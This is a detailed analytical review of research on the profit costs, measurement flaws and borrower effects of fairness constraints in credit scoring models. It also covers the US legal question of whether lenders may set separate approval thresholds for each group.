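Kozodoi and colleagues ran the most extensive test so far of how much fairness methods cost a lender. They applied eight methods to seven credit datasets, including one on Taiwanese credit card customers, two from Kaggle competitions (Give Me Some Credit and Home Credit), and German Credit. In every dataset, they compared applicants under 25 with older applicants, and they measured profit per euro lent.

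Two of the eight methods change the training data: reweighing and Feldman and colleagues' repair of the input features. Three change the training procedure: the prejudice remover, which penalises predictions that depend on group; adversarial debiasing, which trains the model against a second model that predicts each person's group; and a method that optimises accuracy under a fairness constraint. The other three are post-processing methods: reject option classification, a version of the 2016 equalised odds procedure, and Platt scaling, which recalibrates the scores within each group.

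Compared with an unconstrained scorecard, the equalised odds processor reduced profit by 59.73% on average and widened the gap in error rates by 11.08%. Reject option classification reduced profit by 30.71% but narrowed the gap by 74.55%. The prejudice remover reduced profit by only 4.28%.

Kozodoi and colleagues also calculated the highest profit that any method reached at each level of unfairness. This profit fell by 4.91% when the gap in error rates was brought below 0.2, and by more than 35% when the gap was removed entirely. They conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level fairly cheaply, but 0.2 is a lenient target. By the same measure, the lender in the two-group portfolio has a gap of exactly 0.20 before any correction, when repayers have an 84% chance of a loan in one group and a 64% chance in the other.

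### Why the equalised odds processor did so badly

These results seem to contradict Cruz and Hardt, who found that post-processing a single very accurate model matched or beat every alternative they tried. The most likely explanation is that the post-processor in the credit study did not have the applicants' scores as input.

Kozodoi and colleagues published their code, which uses a customised version of AIF360. The standard version's equalised odds tool, written by Pleiss, accepts only yes/no decisions as input. If the customised version has the same limit, it discarded the ranking of applicants.

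The areas under the ROC curve fit this explanation. After the equalised odds correction they were only 0.57 to 0.70, depending on the dataset. For a rule that outputs only yes or no, the area is

(1 + TPR − FPR)/2,

so these values would mean that repayers were only 14 to 40 percentage points more likely to get a loan than defaulters. The difference in the two-group portfolio is 60 points before correction and 50 points after it. Acceptance rates were nearly identical across the eight methods, so the processor lost money by picking worse applicants rather than by lending less.

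It is harder to explain why the processor widened, on average, the gap it was supposed to close. The gap narrowed on four datasets and widened on three (Taiwan, Give Me Some Credit and Home Credit). Sampling error is one possible cause. Give Me Some Credit has 150,000 records, but only about 2% are for people aged 25 or under. If these people defaulted at the average rate, there would be about 200 young defaulters in the whole file and about 40 in a test set containing a fifth of the records. With 40 defaulters, a false positive rate of 0.3 can be estimated only to within about 14 percentage points either way. Percentage changes also exaggerate movements in small gaps, since a gap that grows from 0.02 to 0.05 has widened by 150%.

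Reject option classification uses scores, so missing scores can't explain the 30.71% that it lost. The loss may have been large because the method moves both groups' thresholds by the same distance. Under demographic parity, the average of the most profitable thresholds, weighted by group size, equals the break-even probability. If young people are 4% of applicants, their threshold should therefore fall by 24 points for every point that the other threshold rises. Moving both thresholds equally instead refuses many creditworthy older applicants to close a gap that the lender could have closed mostly by approving a few more young ones.

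The study is good evidence against using AIF360's equalised odds tool on a credit scorecard, but much weaker evidence against setting a separate score threshold for each group, the method Cruz and Hardt tested.

### Opposite gaps that cancel out

Kozodoi and colleagues recommend equalised odds as the most suitable criterion for credit scoring. They measure how far a lender departs from it with the formula

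½ × |(TPR, young − TPR, older) + (FPR, young − FPR, older)|.

The formula adds the two gaps before taking the absolute value, so opposite gaps cancel out, as in the "average odds" difference described earlier.

Suppose a lender's score works well for older applicants, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, but poorly for young ones, with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3. The gaps are −0.2 and +0.2, so the formula gives zero. Yet young repayers are less likely to get a loan than older repayers, and young defaulters are three times as likely to get one as older defaulters. The formula can therefore give zero even when the score predicts badly for one group.

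The formula also affects one of the study's main findings, that several fairness criteria can approximately hold at once. Part of the evidence is a correlation of 0.95 between this measure and the gap in approval rates. As noted earlier, the approval gap is nearly a weighted average of the TPR and FPR gaps when groups repay at similar rates, so this correlation is unsurprising. In the example above, if half of each group repays, the lender approves 50% of each. Demographic parity holds, and the formula wrongly indicates that equalised odds does too.

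Most differences between groups arise because one group's scores are lower, which reduces both its TPR and its FPR. The TPR and FPR gaps then have the same sign and do not cancel, so cancellation is probably not the main reason for the correlation, and a better measure of equalised odds would also track the approval gap closely. But a better measure would diverge from the approval gap whenever the score predicted worse for one group, which would lower the correlation. The size of that drop depends on the TPR and FPR gaps in each test, which the combined measure does not show separately. The correlation of 0.95 therefore mostly reflects arithmetic and is weak evidence on whether a lender that reaches parity also treats repayers alike.

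The formula is also misprinted in the journal version of the article. Kozodoi and colleagues warn in their code repository that two group labels in its last term are the wrong way round. With the labels swapped, the formula subtracts the FPR gap from the TPR gap instead of adding it. The lender in the two-group portfolio, whose gaps are both 0.20, would get a perfect result of zero. A lender that approved one group much more often could therefore appear to satisfy equalised odds.

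*The more the merrier* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) also uses the swapped version of the equalised odds measure. It tests pairs of the same eight methods, taken from different stages, such as reweighing the data and then post-processing the decisions. On German Credit, the paper reports that the best combinations narrowed the gap by nearly a third while losing less than 2% in accuracy. The pairs that ended with the equalised odds processor had the widest gaps, and reweighing followed by that processor was the worst.

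If the code follows the printed formula, these rankings don't show which methods come closest to equalised odds. The accuracy figures are also modest. With age as the only protected attribute, the most accurate combination was right 70% of the time, the same as approving everyone in German Credit.

### Reject option classification on Romanian loans

*Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (Moldovan, 2022) tested twelve methods on German Credit and on 21,568 consumer loans from a Romanian bank, again comparing people under 25 with everyone else. The twelve did not include the 2016 equalised odds procedure. In the Romanian data, roughly 25% of young borrowers and 5% of the rest defaulted, for an overall rate of 5.7%. The uncorrected model approved about 72% of older applicants and 13% of young ones, a 59-point gap compared with the 20-point gap in default rates.

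Reject option classification nearly eliminated the approval gap and reduced profit by only 2.5%, from 0.321 to 0.313. This loss is much smaller than the 30.71% that Kozodoi and colleagues found for the same method, but the 2.5% figure is misleading because it is incomplete.

Moldovan assumed that a repaid loan earns 0.34 of its value and a default loses 0.9. Approving every Romanian applicant would then earn 0.943 × 0.34 − 0.057 × 0.9 = 0.269 per applicant. Moldovan reports this same profit for a method that could not tell repayers from defaulters. The reported figures are consistent with profit per loan approved, but not with the article's formula, which multiplies the two error rates by the gain and the loss. A lender that approves only the safest applicants can earn more per loan but less in total.

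Profit per loan and balanced accuracy together determine what share of applicants each model approved, and so its profit per applicant:

| | Romanian loans, uncorrected | Romanian loans, reject option | German Credit, uncorrected | German Credit, reject option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per loan approved | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.776 | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
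| Share approved | 71% | 65% | 58% | 73% |
| Profit per applicant | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.092 | 0.087 |

On the Romanian loans, the method reduced the lender's total profit by about 10%, four times the percentage fall in profit per loan. On German Credit, profit per loan fell by 24%, but total profit fell by only about 6% because the lender made more loans. The difference between the two measures matters less in Kozodoi and colleagues' comparison, because acceptance rates there hardly varied between methods.

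The table also shows that the Romanian bank would have earned more by approving everyone (0.269 per applicant) than by using the uncorrected model (0.228). The model refused too many people because its threshold did not reflect the lender's actual gains and losses. Compared with a baseline like this, a fairness method can appear to cost little or even to increase profit.

After Moldovan's correction, the lender came close to both demographic parity and equal opportunity, but it did so by making many more bad loans to young people, a side effect that the summary measures obscure. Repayers under 25 were 3 percentage points more likely to get a loan than older repayers, so the equal opportunity gap was small. The average odds difference was 0.153, which means that defaulters under 25 were about 28 points more likely to get a loan than older defaulters, whereas before the correction they had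 been about 22 points less likely.

Moldovan found that three methods brought all of his fairness measures within acceptable limits on the Romanian loans, which he had not expected given the impossibility theorems. The theorems allow this because the resulting rules approved applicants almost at random. Repayers were only 1 to 16 percentage points more likely to be approved than defaulters, compared with 55 points for the uncorrected model.

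Two other rows of the results are unreliable. The figures for calibrated equalised odds and for a training method called grid search are identical in every column, almost certainly because of a copying error. The text says that calibrated equalised odds brought no significant improvement in fairness, but the duplicated figures show almost equal approval rates.

### Thresholds on LendingClub and farm loans

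*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which uses scores, in eight settings. Three involved credit: 100,000 LendingClub loans, 15,845 farm loans backed by the US Small Business Administration, and a credit card dataset. The others covered criminal justice, income, law school, health care and education.

Demographic parity thresholds worked better when the gap was large to begin with. They narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it began above 0.2, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it began below 0.05. Each case is one type of model on one dataset.

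None of the 14 cases with large gaps involves lending, and all 4 with small gaps come from the LendingClub and farm loans. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether the thresholds would help a lender whose approval rates differ widely between groups. The lending tests also compare unusual groups. The LendingClub test uses four income bands, and the farm loan test uses types of business, such as partnerships and corporations.

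| | Approval gap before | Approval gap after |
|---|---|---|
| LendingClub, logistic regression | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| LendingClub, boosted trees | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Farm loans, logistic regression | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| Farm loans, boosted trees | 0.009 | 0.031 |

These changes are small, and one of the three counted as harmful is only 0.001. Every gap stayed well below 0.1, a level researchers often treat as acceptable. Equalised odds thresholds had a larger effect on the farm loans, where they widened the gap in error rates for boosted trees from 0.073 to 0.177. On the credit card data, they widened the gap for all three models tested, from starting values below 0.02. So a lender whose groups already have similar error rates has little to gain from the correction and may widen the gap between them.

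The correction changed the number of borrowers flagged as likely to default far more than it changed the gaps between income bands. Before the correction, the boosted trees flagged fewer than 4% of LendingClub borrowers in any band, and flagged the lowest band 2.8 times as often as the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, but the model flagged about 40% of every band, twice the share that actually defaulted. A lender that refused everyone flagged would have refused ten times as many people, including more of the low-income borrowers the correction was meant to help.

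The parity requirement did not cause all of this increase. The uncorrected model flagged only people with at least a 50% chance of default, while ThresholdOptimizer chose thresholds that maximised balanced accuracy. When 20% of borrowers default, balanced accuracy weights a missed defaulter four times as heavily as a wrongly refused repayer, so maximising it would have led to many more refusals even without a fairness constraint. The study did not include that unconstrained version. A lender could avoid the problem by setting thresholds to maximise its own profit.

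The study's checks on small groups also matter for credit data. In the criminal justice and income tests, groups with fewer than 30 people in the test set, such as one of seven Asian defendants, largely determined the results. With these groups left out, the thresholds narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases with large gaps.

The remaining failure came from setting thresholds on the same data used to train the model. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, can fit its training data almost perfectly, so it makes too few errors there to show how the groups will differ among new people. On the education data, thresholds set this way widened the gap from 0.235 to 0.363, while thresholds set on separate data cut it to 0.007. A lender with a complex model should therefore set thresholds on loans kept out of training.

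### A penalty during training

*findr* tested a fairness penalty on eight public credit datasets, each split into two groups at age 25. To measure departures from equalised odds, it compares the two groups' score distributions separately among repayers and among defaulters, then adds the two distances, so opposite gaps can't cancel out. Each distance is the size of the gap in approval rates, averaged over every possible threshold, so the penalty doesn't depend on where the lender sets its cut-off.

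The loss in predictive performance varied widely between datasets. With a strong penalty, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.774 to 0.665 on the Taiwanese credit card data and from 0.641 to 0.513 on a set of vehicle loans, where the model did little better than random guessing. The area barely changed on British credit data and a version of German Credit. A mild penalty often had almost no effect. On the Taiwanese data, a penalty one-tenth as strong left the area at 0.774.

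Removing a small gap could still cause a large loss in predictive quality. In a dataset from a 2010 data-mining competition, the groups' scores began only about 0.025 apart by this measure, but removing that difference caused one of the largest losses among the eight datasets. This agrees with the shape of Kozodoi and colleagues' frontier, on which the last part of the gap is the most expensive to remove.

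The study shows that an average cost across several datasets, such as 4.91%, is a poor predictor of the cost to any one lender. It measured neither profit nor the performance of group thresholds, so it doesn't settle whether a lender should correct its model during or after training.

### Small, old and missing race

German Credit appears in nearly all of these studies, but it is one of the least informative datasets. It has 1,000 borrowers from the 1970s, 30% of whom defaulted, compared with 4% to 7% in the British, Romanian and Give Me Some Credit files. About 190 of the borrowers are 25 or under, and perhaps 75 of those defaulted. A test set of 30% of the records would have about 23 young defaulters, so a different decision for one of them would change the group's FPR by more than four percentage points. If a method narrows the gap by a few points on this dataset, the improvement may be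 due to chance.

The original file also has mislabelled categories. *findr* uses South German Credit, a later version that corrects them. Mislabelling affects any comparison that relies on what the codes mean, but not how well a model predicts, since the model is trained on the same codes whatever their labels. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues used sex as a second protected attribute, although the file does not reliably record it.

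None of these credit experiments groups borrowers by race, the attribute at the centre of the 2016 study and of much of the debate about credit scores. Age is a convenient substitute because lenders record it, but findings about age may not carry over to race for three reasons:

- Young applicants are usually a small minority, between 2% and 23% of each dataset that *findr* used. Approving more of them under demographic parity costs little in total, while equalised odds can force a lender to predict less well for everyone else.
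- Many young people have short credit histories because they have not had time to build long ones. More time will fix that, but it won't remove differences in wealth or income between racial groups.
- Everyone over 25 was once under 25, so unequal treatment by age partly evens out over a lifetime. Unequal treatment by race does not.

The profit figures from these studies therefore estimate the cost of treating young applicants more equally. The 2016 study remains the main evidence on race.

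### Repayment is known only for approved applicants

A more basic fault in most loan datasets is that they show repayment only for people who got a loan, a problem researchers call selective labels. The LendingClub and farm loan files, for example, contain only loans that were paid off or written off. Kozodoi and colleagues note that lenders train their scorecards on applicants they accepted in the past, who are not a random sample of all applicants.

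This can make a fair rule look unfair. Take the earlier example of 100 repayers and 100 defaulters, and suppose two groups both have exactly this mix of scores. In the past, the lender approved people in group A who scored above 600, but required more than 650 in group B. It now plans to use a threshold of 700 for everyone:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True TPR | 50/100 = 0.50 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
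| True FPR | 5/100 = 0.05 | 5/100 = 0.05 |
| Repayers in the records | 95 | 80 |
| Defaulters in the records | 50 | 20 |
| TPR in the records | 50/95 = 0.53 | 50/80 = 0.63 |
| FPR in the records | 5/50 = 0.10 | 5/20 = 0.25 |

The new rule satisfies both equalised odds and demographic parity exactly, but it appears to favour group B in the records because the old rule removed that group's lower-scoring applicants from the data. If a lender tried to make the rule fairer by closing this apparent gap, reducing group B's recorded TPR to 0.53, the group's true TPR would fall to about 0.42 and it would again face a stricter standard, as it did in the past.

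A second distortion arises if the old decisions depended on something missing from the records. Suppose a third of all applicants who score between 600 and 650 would repay, but a loan officer approved only those with a steady job, 60% of whom repaid. A model trained on the records predicts a 60% chance of repayment for everyone in this range. If the lender then lowers its threshold for one group to meet a fairness target, it will lend to people without steady jobs and have far more defaults than it expected.

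The costs reported above may differ from those a real lender would face, because the experiments only include people whom an earlier lender had already accepted. To raise a group's approval rate, a real lender would have to lend to people it used to refuse, on whom it has no repayment data. Those people are likely to be riskier than the additional borrowers in the experiments, so the true cost could be higher. It could also be lower if the earlier lender turned away good applicants out of prejudice.

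Hardt et al. and Blattner and Nelson both used records of other debts, which can fill part of the gap. But these records don't show how someone would have handled the loan they were refused, and they don't exist for people with no other credit.

The more direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random and record whether they repay. Moldovan describes such a proposal by Kilbertus and colleagues, who replace fixed decision rules with partly random ones because models trained on past lending decisions perform below their potential. A lender could approve, say, one in fifty of the applicants it would normally refuse and use their repayments to estimate each group's error rates. It would lose money on many of these loans, and some borrowers would end up with debts they could not repay.

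## Whether the constraints help the borrowers they are meant for

A lender can satisfy equal opportunity without making any additional loans. In the two-group portfolio, the lender did so by refusing people in group A whom the model had approved. Group B got the same loans as before, and the lender's profit fell.

### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down of this kind follows from the usual way of enforcing fairness criteria. Demographic parity and equal opportunity each require a rate to be equal across groups but don't specify how high it should be. Developers usually settle this by choosing the most accurate model that meets the criterion.

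Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the model is least confident about it, and every group has some decisions like this. A developer who wants to keep accuracy high will therefore refuse some marginal applicants in the better-off group as well as approving some in the other. Raising the worse-off group to the better-off group's level would mean overturning decisions the model is more confident about. In the portfolio, raising group B's true positive rate to 0.84 would leave accuracy at 72.9%, compared with 73.8% when the lender refuses people in group A instead. It would also turn the profit of 606 into a loss of about 247.

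Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two fairness toolkits. They used Fairlearn to enforce three criteria on census income data, and AIF360 to reweigh German Credit. Each time, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's rate fell. These cases are milder than the portfolio because one group gained, but they still count the other group's loss as levelling down because that loss did not help produce the gain. They add that developers often report only the gap between groups, which hides the loss. They also cite computer vision research in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate of every group.

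They object to more than the lost benefits. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. The closure treated everyone equally, but it signalled to black residents that white residents would rather have no pools than share them. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified, for example to remove an entrenched advantage in competition for something scarce. Like the scarcity defence of lotteries, this justification could apply to a lender with a fixed sum to lend, but not to the portfolio's lender.

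Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. Suppose a regulator required the portfolio's lender to approve at least 70% of repayers in each group. The lender would leave group A alone and approve a random sixth of the people it had refused in group B:

| | Original model | Equalised odds | Minimum TPR of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, group A | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| TPR, group B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
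| Approved, group A | 720 | 600 | 720 |
| Approved, group B | 340 | 450 | 450 |
| Profit | 720 | 350 | 430 |

Group B gets the same loans under the minimum rate as under equalised odds, while 120 more people in group A get loans and the lender earns 80 more. But somebody has to choose the minimum, and the lender would make no profit if it were about 0.79. The extra loans may still not be good for group B, because most of the additional borrowers default, as they do under equalised odds.

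### How lending changes a group's scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what happens to a group after the lender has made its decisions. Hardt was also one of the authors of this paper. In their model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. Someone whom the lender refuses keeps the same score on average. If repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150, as in their simulation, a borrower who repays with probability p can expect a change of

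75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

Borrowers gain from a loan on average if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs that chance to be at least 80%. Lending to people whose chance is between 67% and 80% would therefore benefit them on average but lose the lender money.

Take an invented group of 1,000 people in five equal bands, with chances of repaying of 90%, 75%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The lender approves the best band first:

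| Approval rate | Chance of repaying in the last band approved | Average score change across the group | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 | 100 |
| 40% | 75% | +14.3 | 50 |
| 60% | 60% | +11.3 | −150 |
| 80% | 40% | −0.8 | −550 |
| 100% | 20% | −21.8 | −1,150 |

Liu and colleagues call the average score change, plotted against the approval rate, the outcome curve. It always has a single hump, because the lender approves people in order of their chance of repaying. In this example:

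- The lender earns most at an approval rate of 20%.
- Between 20% and about 61%, the group does better than it would under the lender's most profitable rule. Its best rate is 40%.
- Between 61% and 79%, the average score still rises, but by less than it would under the most profitable rule. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm.
- At about 79%, the average doesn't change, which they call stagnation. Above that it declines, which they call active harm.

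Liu and colleagues prove that maximising profit never lowers a group's average credit score, provided the chance of repayment at which a loan becomes profitable is higher than the chance at which it raises the borrower's expected score. A fairness constraint can move the group to almost any point on the curve relating the share of its members who get loans to the average change in their scores, so it can lower the group's average score as well as raise it.

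### When each criterion lends too much or too little

Demographic parity can lower a disadvantaged group's average score when the group is small, because the lender then sets the common approval rate mostly to suit the larger group. If the most profitable approval rate for the larger group is 85%, the lender will approve nearly 85% of the small group too. In the example, this would lower the small group's average score by about 6 points.

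Equal opportunity can lead to over-lending in the same way, depending on the true positive rate in the larger group. If the lender approves 90% of repayers in that group, it has to approve about 76% of the smaller group in the example to match that rate, and the smaller group's average score still rises slightly. If it approves 95%, it has to approve about 86% of the smaller group, whose average score then falls by about 7 points.

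Neither criterion is always safer. Liu and colleagues found cases where demographic parity lowers a group's scores and equal opportunity raises them, and other cases where the reverse happens. Equal opportunity is safer if the two groups' score distributions differ only in their average, the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score, and one further mild condition holds. It then raises the disadvantaged group's average score whenever demographic parity does, and also for some group sizes at which demographic parity lowers it.

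Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group when its members' chances of repaying vary widely. Demographic parity never does this if that group starts with the lower approval rate. Suppose 300 of the group's 1,000 members have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 5% chance. In another group of 1,000, half have a 90% chance and half have a 70% chance. A lender that requires at least an 80% chance approves 30% of the first group and 50% of the second, but those approvals cover 89% of the first group's repayers and only 56% of the second's. The cheapest way for the lender to equalise these rates is to cut approvals in the first group from 300 to about 189, even though everyone who loses a loan has a 95% chance of repaying.

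Applying the same score changes to the two-group portfolio shows how little its borrowers gain from any of the constraints:

| Rule | Average score change, group A | Average score change, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | +43.2 | +21.0 |
| Equal opportunity | +32.9 | +21.0 |
| Equalised odds | +36.0 | +11.3 |
| Minimum TPR of 0.70 | +43.2 | +11.3 |
| Demographic parity, highest profit | +20.4 | +21.0 |
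| Demographic parity, highest accuracy | +43.2 | −12.7 |

Neither group does better under any of the rules than under the original model. The lender has to pick group B's extra borrowers at random, and only 27% of them would repay. That is far below the two thirds needed for a loan to raise their credit scores on average. With a score that ranked applicants well, the lender could start with people just below its threshold, and group B might gain.

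The case for a constraint is stronger when the lender's scores for the disadvantaged group are too low. The lender then lends that group less than would be profitable, so approving more of its members is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues conclude that measurement error should be part of the argument for using these criteria.

### The simulation on credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested their model on the Federal Reserve data used in the 2016 study, comparing black and white people. They tried two lenders, one losing 4 times and the other 10 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

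With the ratio of 4, demographic parity lowered the average score of black people. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation changed it by about the same amount, and neither lowered it. With the ratio of 10, no rule caused a decline. A lender with that ratio needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it lends very cautiously and leaves out many more people who would benefit from a loan.

The scores and repayment rates in this simulation are real, but the effects of lending are assumed. The results depend heavily on the assumption that a default lowers a score by twice as many points as a repayment raises it. If both moved the score by 75 points, the average score in the five-band example would rise by 10.5 points even if the lender approved everyone.

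The measure of default probably makes extra lending look more harmful than it is. As in the 2016 study, the data count a default on any account, and many of those defaults would have happened without a new loan. Black borrowers defaulted on new accounts at a rate of 21.7%, and at that rate the average borrower would gain about 26 points. These borrowers had already passed some lender's checks, so the people a constraint would add are likely to default more often. But default on new accounts is so much rarer than default on any account that the predicted decline is doubtful.

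A credit score is also a narrow measure of welfare. It leaves out what the borrower does with the money, such as buying a car to get to work. The average score can also rise while many borrowers end up in serious debt. Liu and colleagues note that most of their results also hold for other measures of well-being, as long as someone can estimate how a loan changes them.

If a lender has such an estimate, Liu and colleagues suggest using it to set the approval rate directly. The lender decides how much profit it is willing to give up, then chooses the rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score within that limit. In the five-band example, a lender willing to give up 50 in profit would approve 40% of the group instead of 20%, and the average gain would rise from 10.5 to 14.3 points. This rule doesn't compare the group with any other, so it gives the lender no reason to make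 one group worse off to match another. But a wrong estimate could lead the lender to make loans that harm borrowers.

### When a fairer rule also pays the lender

Extra lending may cost less than it first appears, because some of the new borrowers will come back as better customers. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (November 2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo work out when this is enough to make a fairer rule better for the lender too.

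With the portfolio's gains and losses, a lender breaks even on an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. If that person repays, their chance might rise to 85%, and a second loan would then earn the lender 0.25 on average. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time. The first loan therefore adds 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 in expected future profit, so the lender could accept applicants slightly below its usual 80% threshold and still make a profit on average.

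Whether the lender benefits overall depends on how it pursues fairness. Valdrighi and colleagues compare Rawlsian fairness, which judges a rule by how the worst-off group fares, with egalitarian fairness, which aims to close the gap between groups. In their model, the Rawlsian approach never lowers any group's approval rate. The egalitarian approach may close the gap partly by refusing more people in the better-off group. The lender then loses future customers there, and that loss can outweigh what it gains from the other group.

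The simulation again used the Federal Reserve's scores for black and white people. Repaying a loan added 75 points to an applicant's score, defaulting removed 150 and being refused removed 50. The lender earned 1 unit from a repaid loan and lost 5 from a default. Under the Rawlsian approach, the lender could lower the threshold for black applicants from about 655 to about 580, leave the threshold for white applicants unchanged, and do at least as well after scores had adjusted. If repayment added 150 points instead, the threshold for black applicants could fall to about 550. Under the egalitarian approach, the lender did best by ignoring fairness, because fairness required a higher threshold for white applicants, who made up 88% of the total.

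This second argument against levelling down, based on the lender's own interest, has two weaknesses. The lender gets the future profit only if successful borrowers return to it rather than to a competitor. And Valdrighi and colleagues measured fairness in this simulation by the share of people refused, so a rule can count as fairer even if many of the new borrowers default.

A lender that judges its rule by accuracy can be misled. In one test, repayment did not raise a borrower's credit score, but default still lowered it by 150 points. Giving more weight to fairness led the lender to approve black applicants who were more likely to default than repay. Many did default, their scores fell, and the lender then correctly refused them. Its accuracy improved because these applicants had become less creditworthy. When the lender counted only its gains and losses on actual loans, this false improvement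 disappeared.

### Equal money and equal effort

Approval rates and error rates do not account for loan size. Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, illustrate this with invented data on two groups. Both have average incomes of about $50,000 and a 50% chance of approval, but one group asks for an average of $500,000 and the other for $550,000. The average amount lent per applicant therefore differs by about $25,000, even though the approval rates are equal.

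Pichler and colleagues found that enforcing demographic parity or equalised odds on a trained model widened this gap. Under exact equalised odds, the gap was $25,384 and accuracy fell from 83.3% to about 79.5%. The data already had a gap of about $25,000, so the widening was probably small, and it matters more that neither criterion narrowed the gap.

Their alternative, equal funding, also uses a linear program to adjust the model's decisions, but requires the average amount lent per applicant to be the same in both groups. It closed the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. If the lender kept approving half of all applicants, it would have to approve about 52% of the group that asks for less and 48% of the other, which would violate demographic parity.

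Equal funding makes sense if one group's members ask for less because they expect to be refused. If they need smaller loans, the gap does them no harm. In either case, a larger loan leaves the borrower with more to repay. A lender using this method could replace the amount lent with any other measure of benefit, including the expected score changes that Liu and colleagues use.

*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, July 2026) examines what refused applicants would have to do to get approved. If one refused applicant needs to earn $200 more and another needs to earn $400 more, the second faces a greater burden. The paper defines effort as the smallest weighted change in features such as income, debt and credit score that would take an applicant over the approval threshold. Effort parity requires the average effort among refused applicants to be the same in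 each group.

In a test on 9,195 American mortgages from 2018, women and men defaulted equally often, at about 7%, and had similar credit scores. Yet among those the model would refuse, women were further from approval than men, even after the model met demographic parity or equalised odds. The size of the difference varied a lot between the five runs, so the result is only moderate evidence of a real gap. Everyone in the data had received a mortgage, so the test included nobody whom a lender had refused.

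Adding a penalty for unequal effort during training cut the gap by more than half with little loss of predictive performance. A version that accounted for knock-on effects, such as higher income reducing a person's debt ratio, cut it by more than 90% but predicted less well and increased expected losses.

Effort parity can also lead to levelling down. Fang and colleagues suggest that their first penalty may have made the model stricter with marginal applicants. Suppose 100 refused women each need to earn $400 more to qualify. If the lender refuses another 100 women who each need only $50 more, the average extra income needed falls to $225, but no one finds it easier to get a loan. An auditor would have to check the number of refusals as well as the average effort.

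Fang and colleagues argue that post-processing can't reduce effort gaps because it leaves the model's decision boundary unchanged. This is true of random changes to yes/no decisions, but lowering a group's threshold brings everyone in the group closer to approval. The group's average effort may still not fall, because the people who were closest to the threshold get loans and drop out of the average.

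### Learning the effects from borrowers' records

None of these studies followed borrowers after a lender adopted a fairness constraint. Liu and colleagues, like Valdrighi and colleagues, combined proofs with simulations in which they assumed how loans change scores. Pichler and colleagues' loan example is entirely invented. Fang and colleagues used real borrowers, but calculated the effort each would need instead of observing whether anyone made it.

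In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) offer a way to replace these assumptions with data. Their algorithm, ELF, needs records of how people fared after past decisions, such as their savings rate two years later, and the probability that the old model would make each of those decisions.

ELF uses these records to estimate how people would have fared under a new model. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 20% of the time and the new one would approve them 60% of the time, each recorded outcome of such an approval counts three times. ELF uses one part of the data to choose a candidate model and the rest to test it. It might test whether a disadvantaged group's average savings rate would be at least as high as under the old model. ELF returns the candidate only if it passes with the confidence the lender sets, such as 95%. Otherwise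 it returns "No Solution Found".

The guarantee holds only if the effects of lending haven't changed since the lender collected the data. This is a strong assumption when each outcome takes years to observe, since a recession could make the same loan much riskier. The old model must also have had some chance of making every decision that the new one might make. A lender with a strict threshold can't meet this condition, because of the selective labels described earlier. A lender that had used the 2016 procedure on the two-group portfolio would have some of the missing evidence, because it would have randomly approved some applicants in group B whom it would otherwise have refused.

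## Whether lenders may set thresholds by group

A lender that sets thresholds by group has to know each applicant's group and use it in the decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate "with respect to any aspect of a credit transaction" on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. In the two-group portfolio, the equalised odds rule gives loans to a sixth of the applicants whom the model refuses in group B, but to none of those it refuses in group A. If the groups are races, anyone refused in group A can complain that an otherwise identical applicant of another race had a chance of a loan.

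### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in lending

That is a disparate treatment complaint. Disparate impact concerns neutral rules, such as a single threshold for all applicants. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), such a rule was lawful in credit if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet by means with less disparate impact.

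Gaps in approval rates were evidence in a disparate-impact case, but the law never required lenders to close them. A lender could defend a single threshold by showing that its score predicted repayment and that no comparable score had a smaller effect on the disadvantaged group. Unequal true positive rates were not a legal test. Lenders had a reason to narrow the gaps that demographic parity and equalised odds measure, but the most direct way, setting a different threshold for each group, exposed them to a claim of disparate treatment.

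The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. ECOA has no equivalent clause for credit scores.

### Arguments that group thresholds could be lawful

That silence is weak evidence that Congress left lenders free to use separate cut-offs, because a threshold is plainly an "aspect of a credit transaction" and the general ban already covers it.

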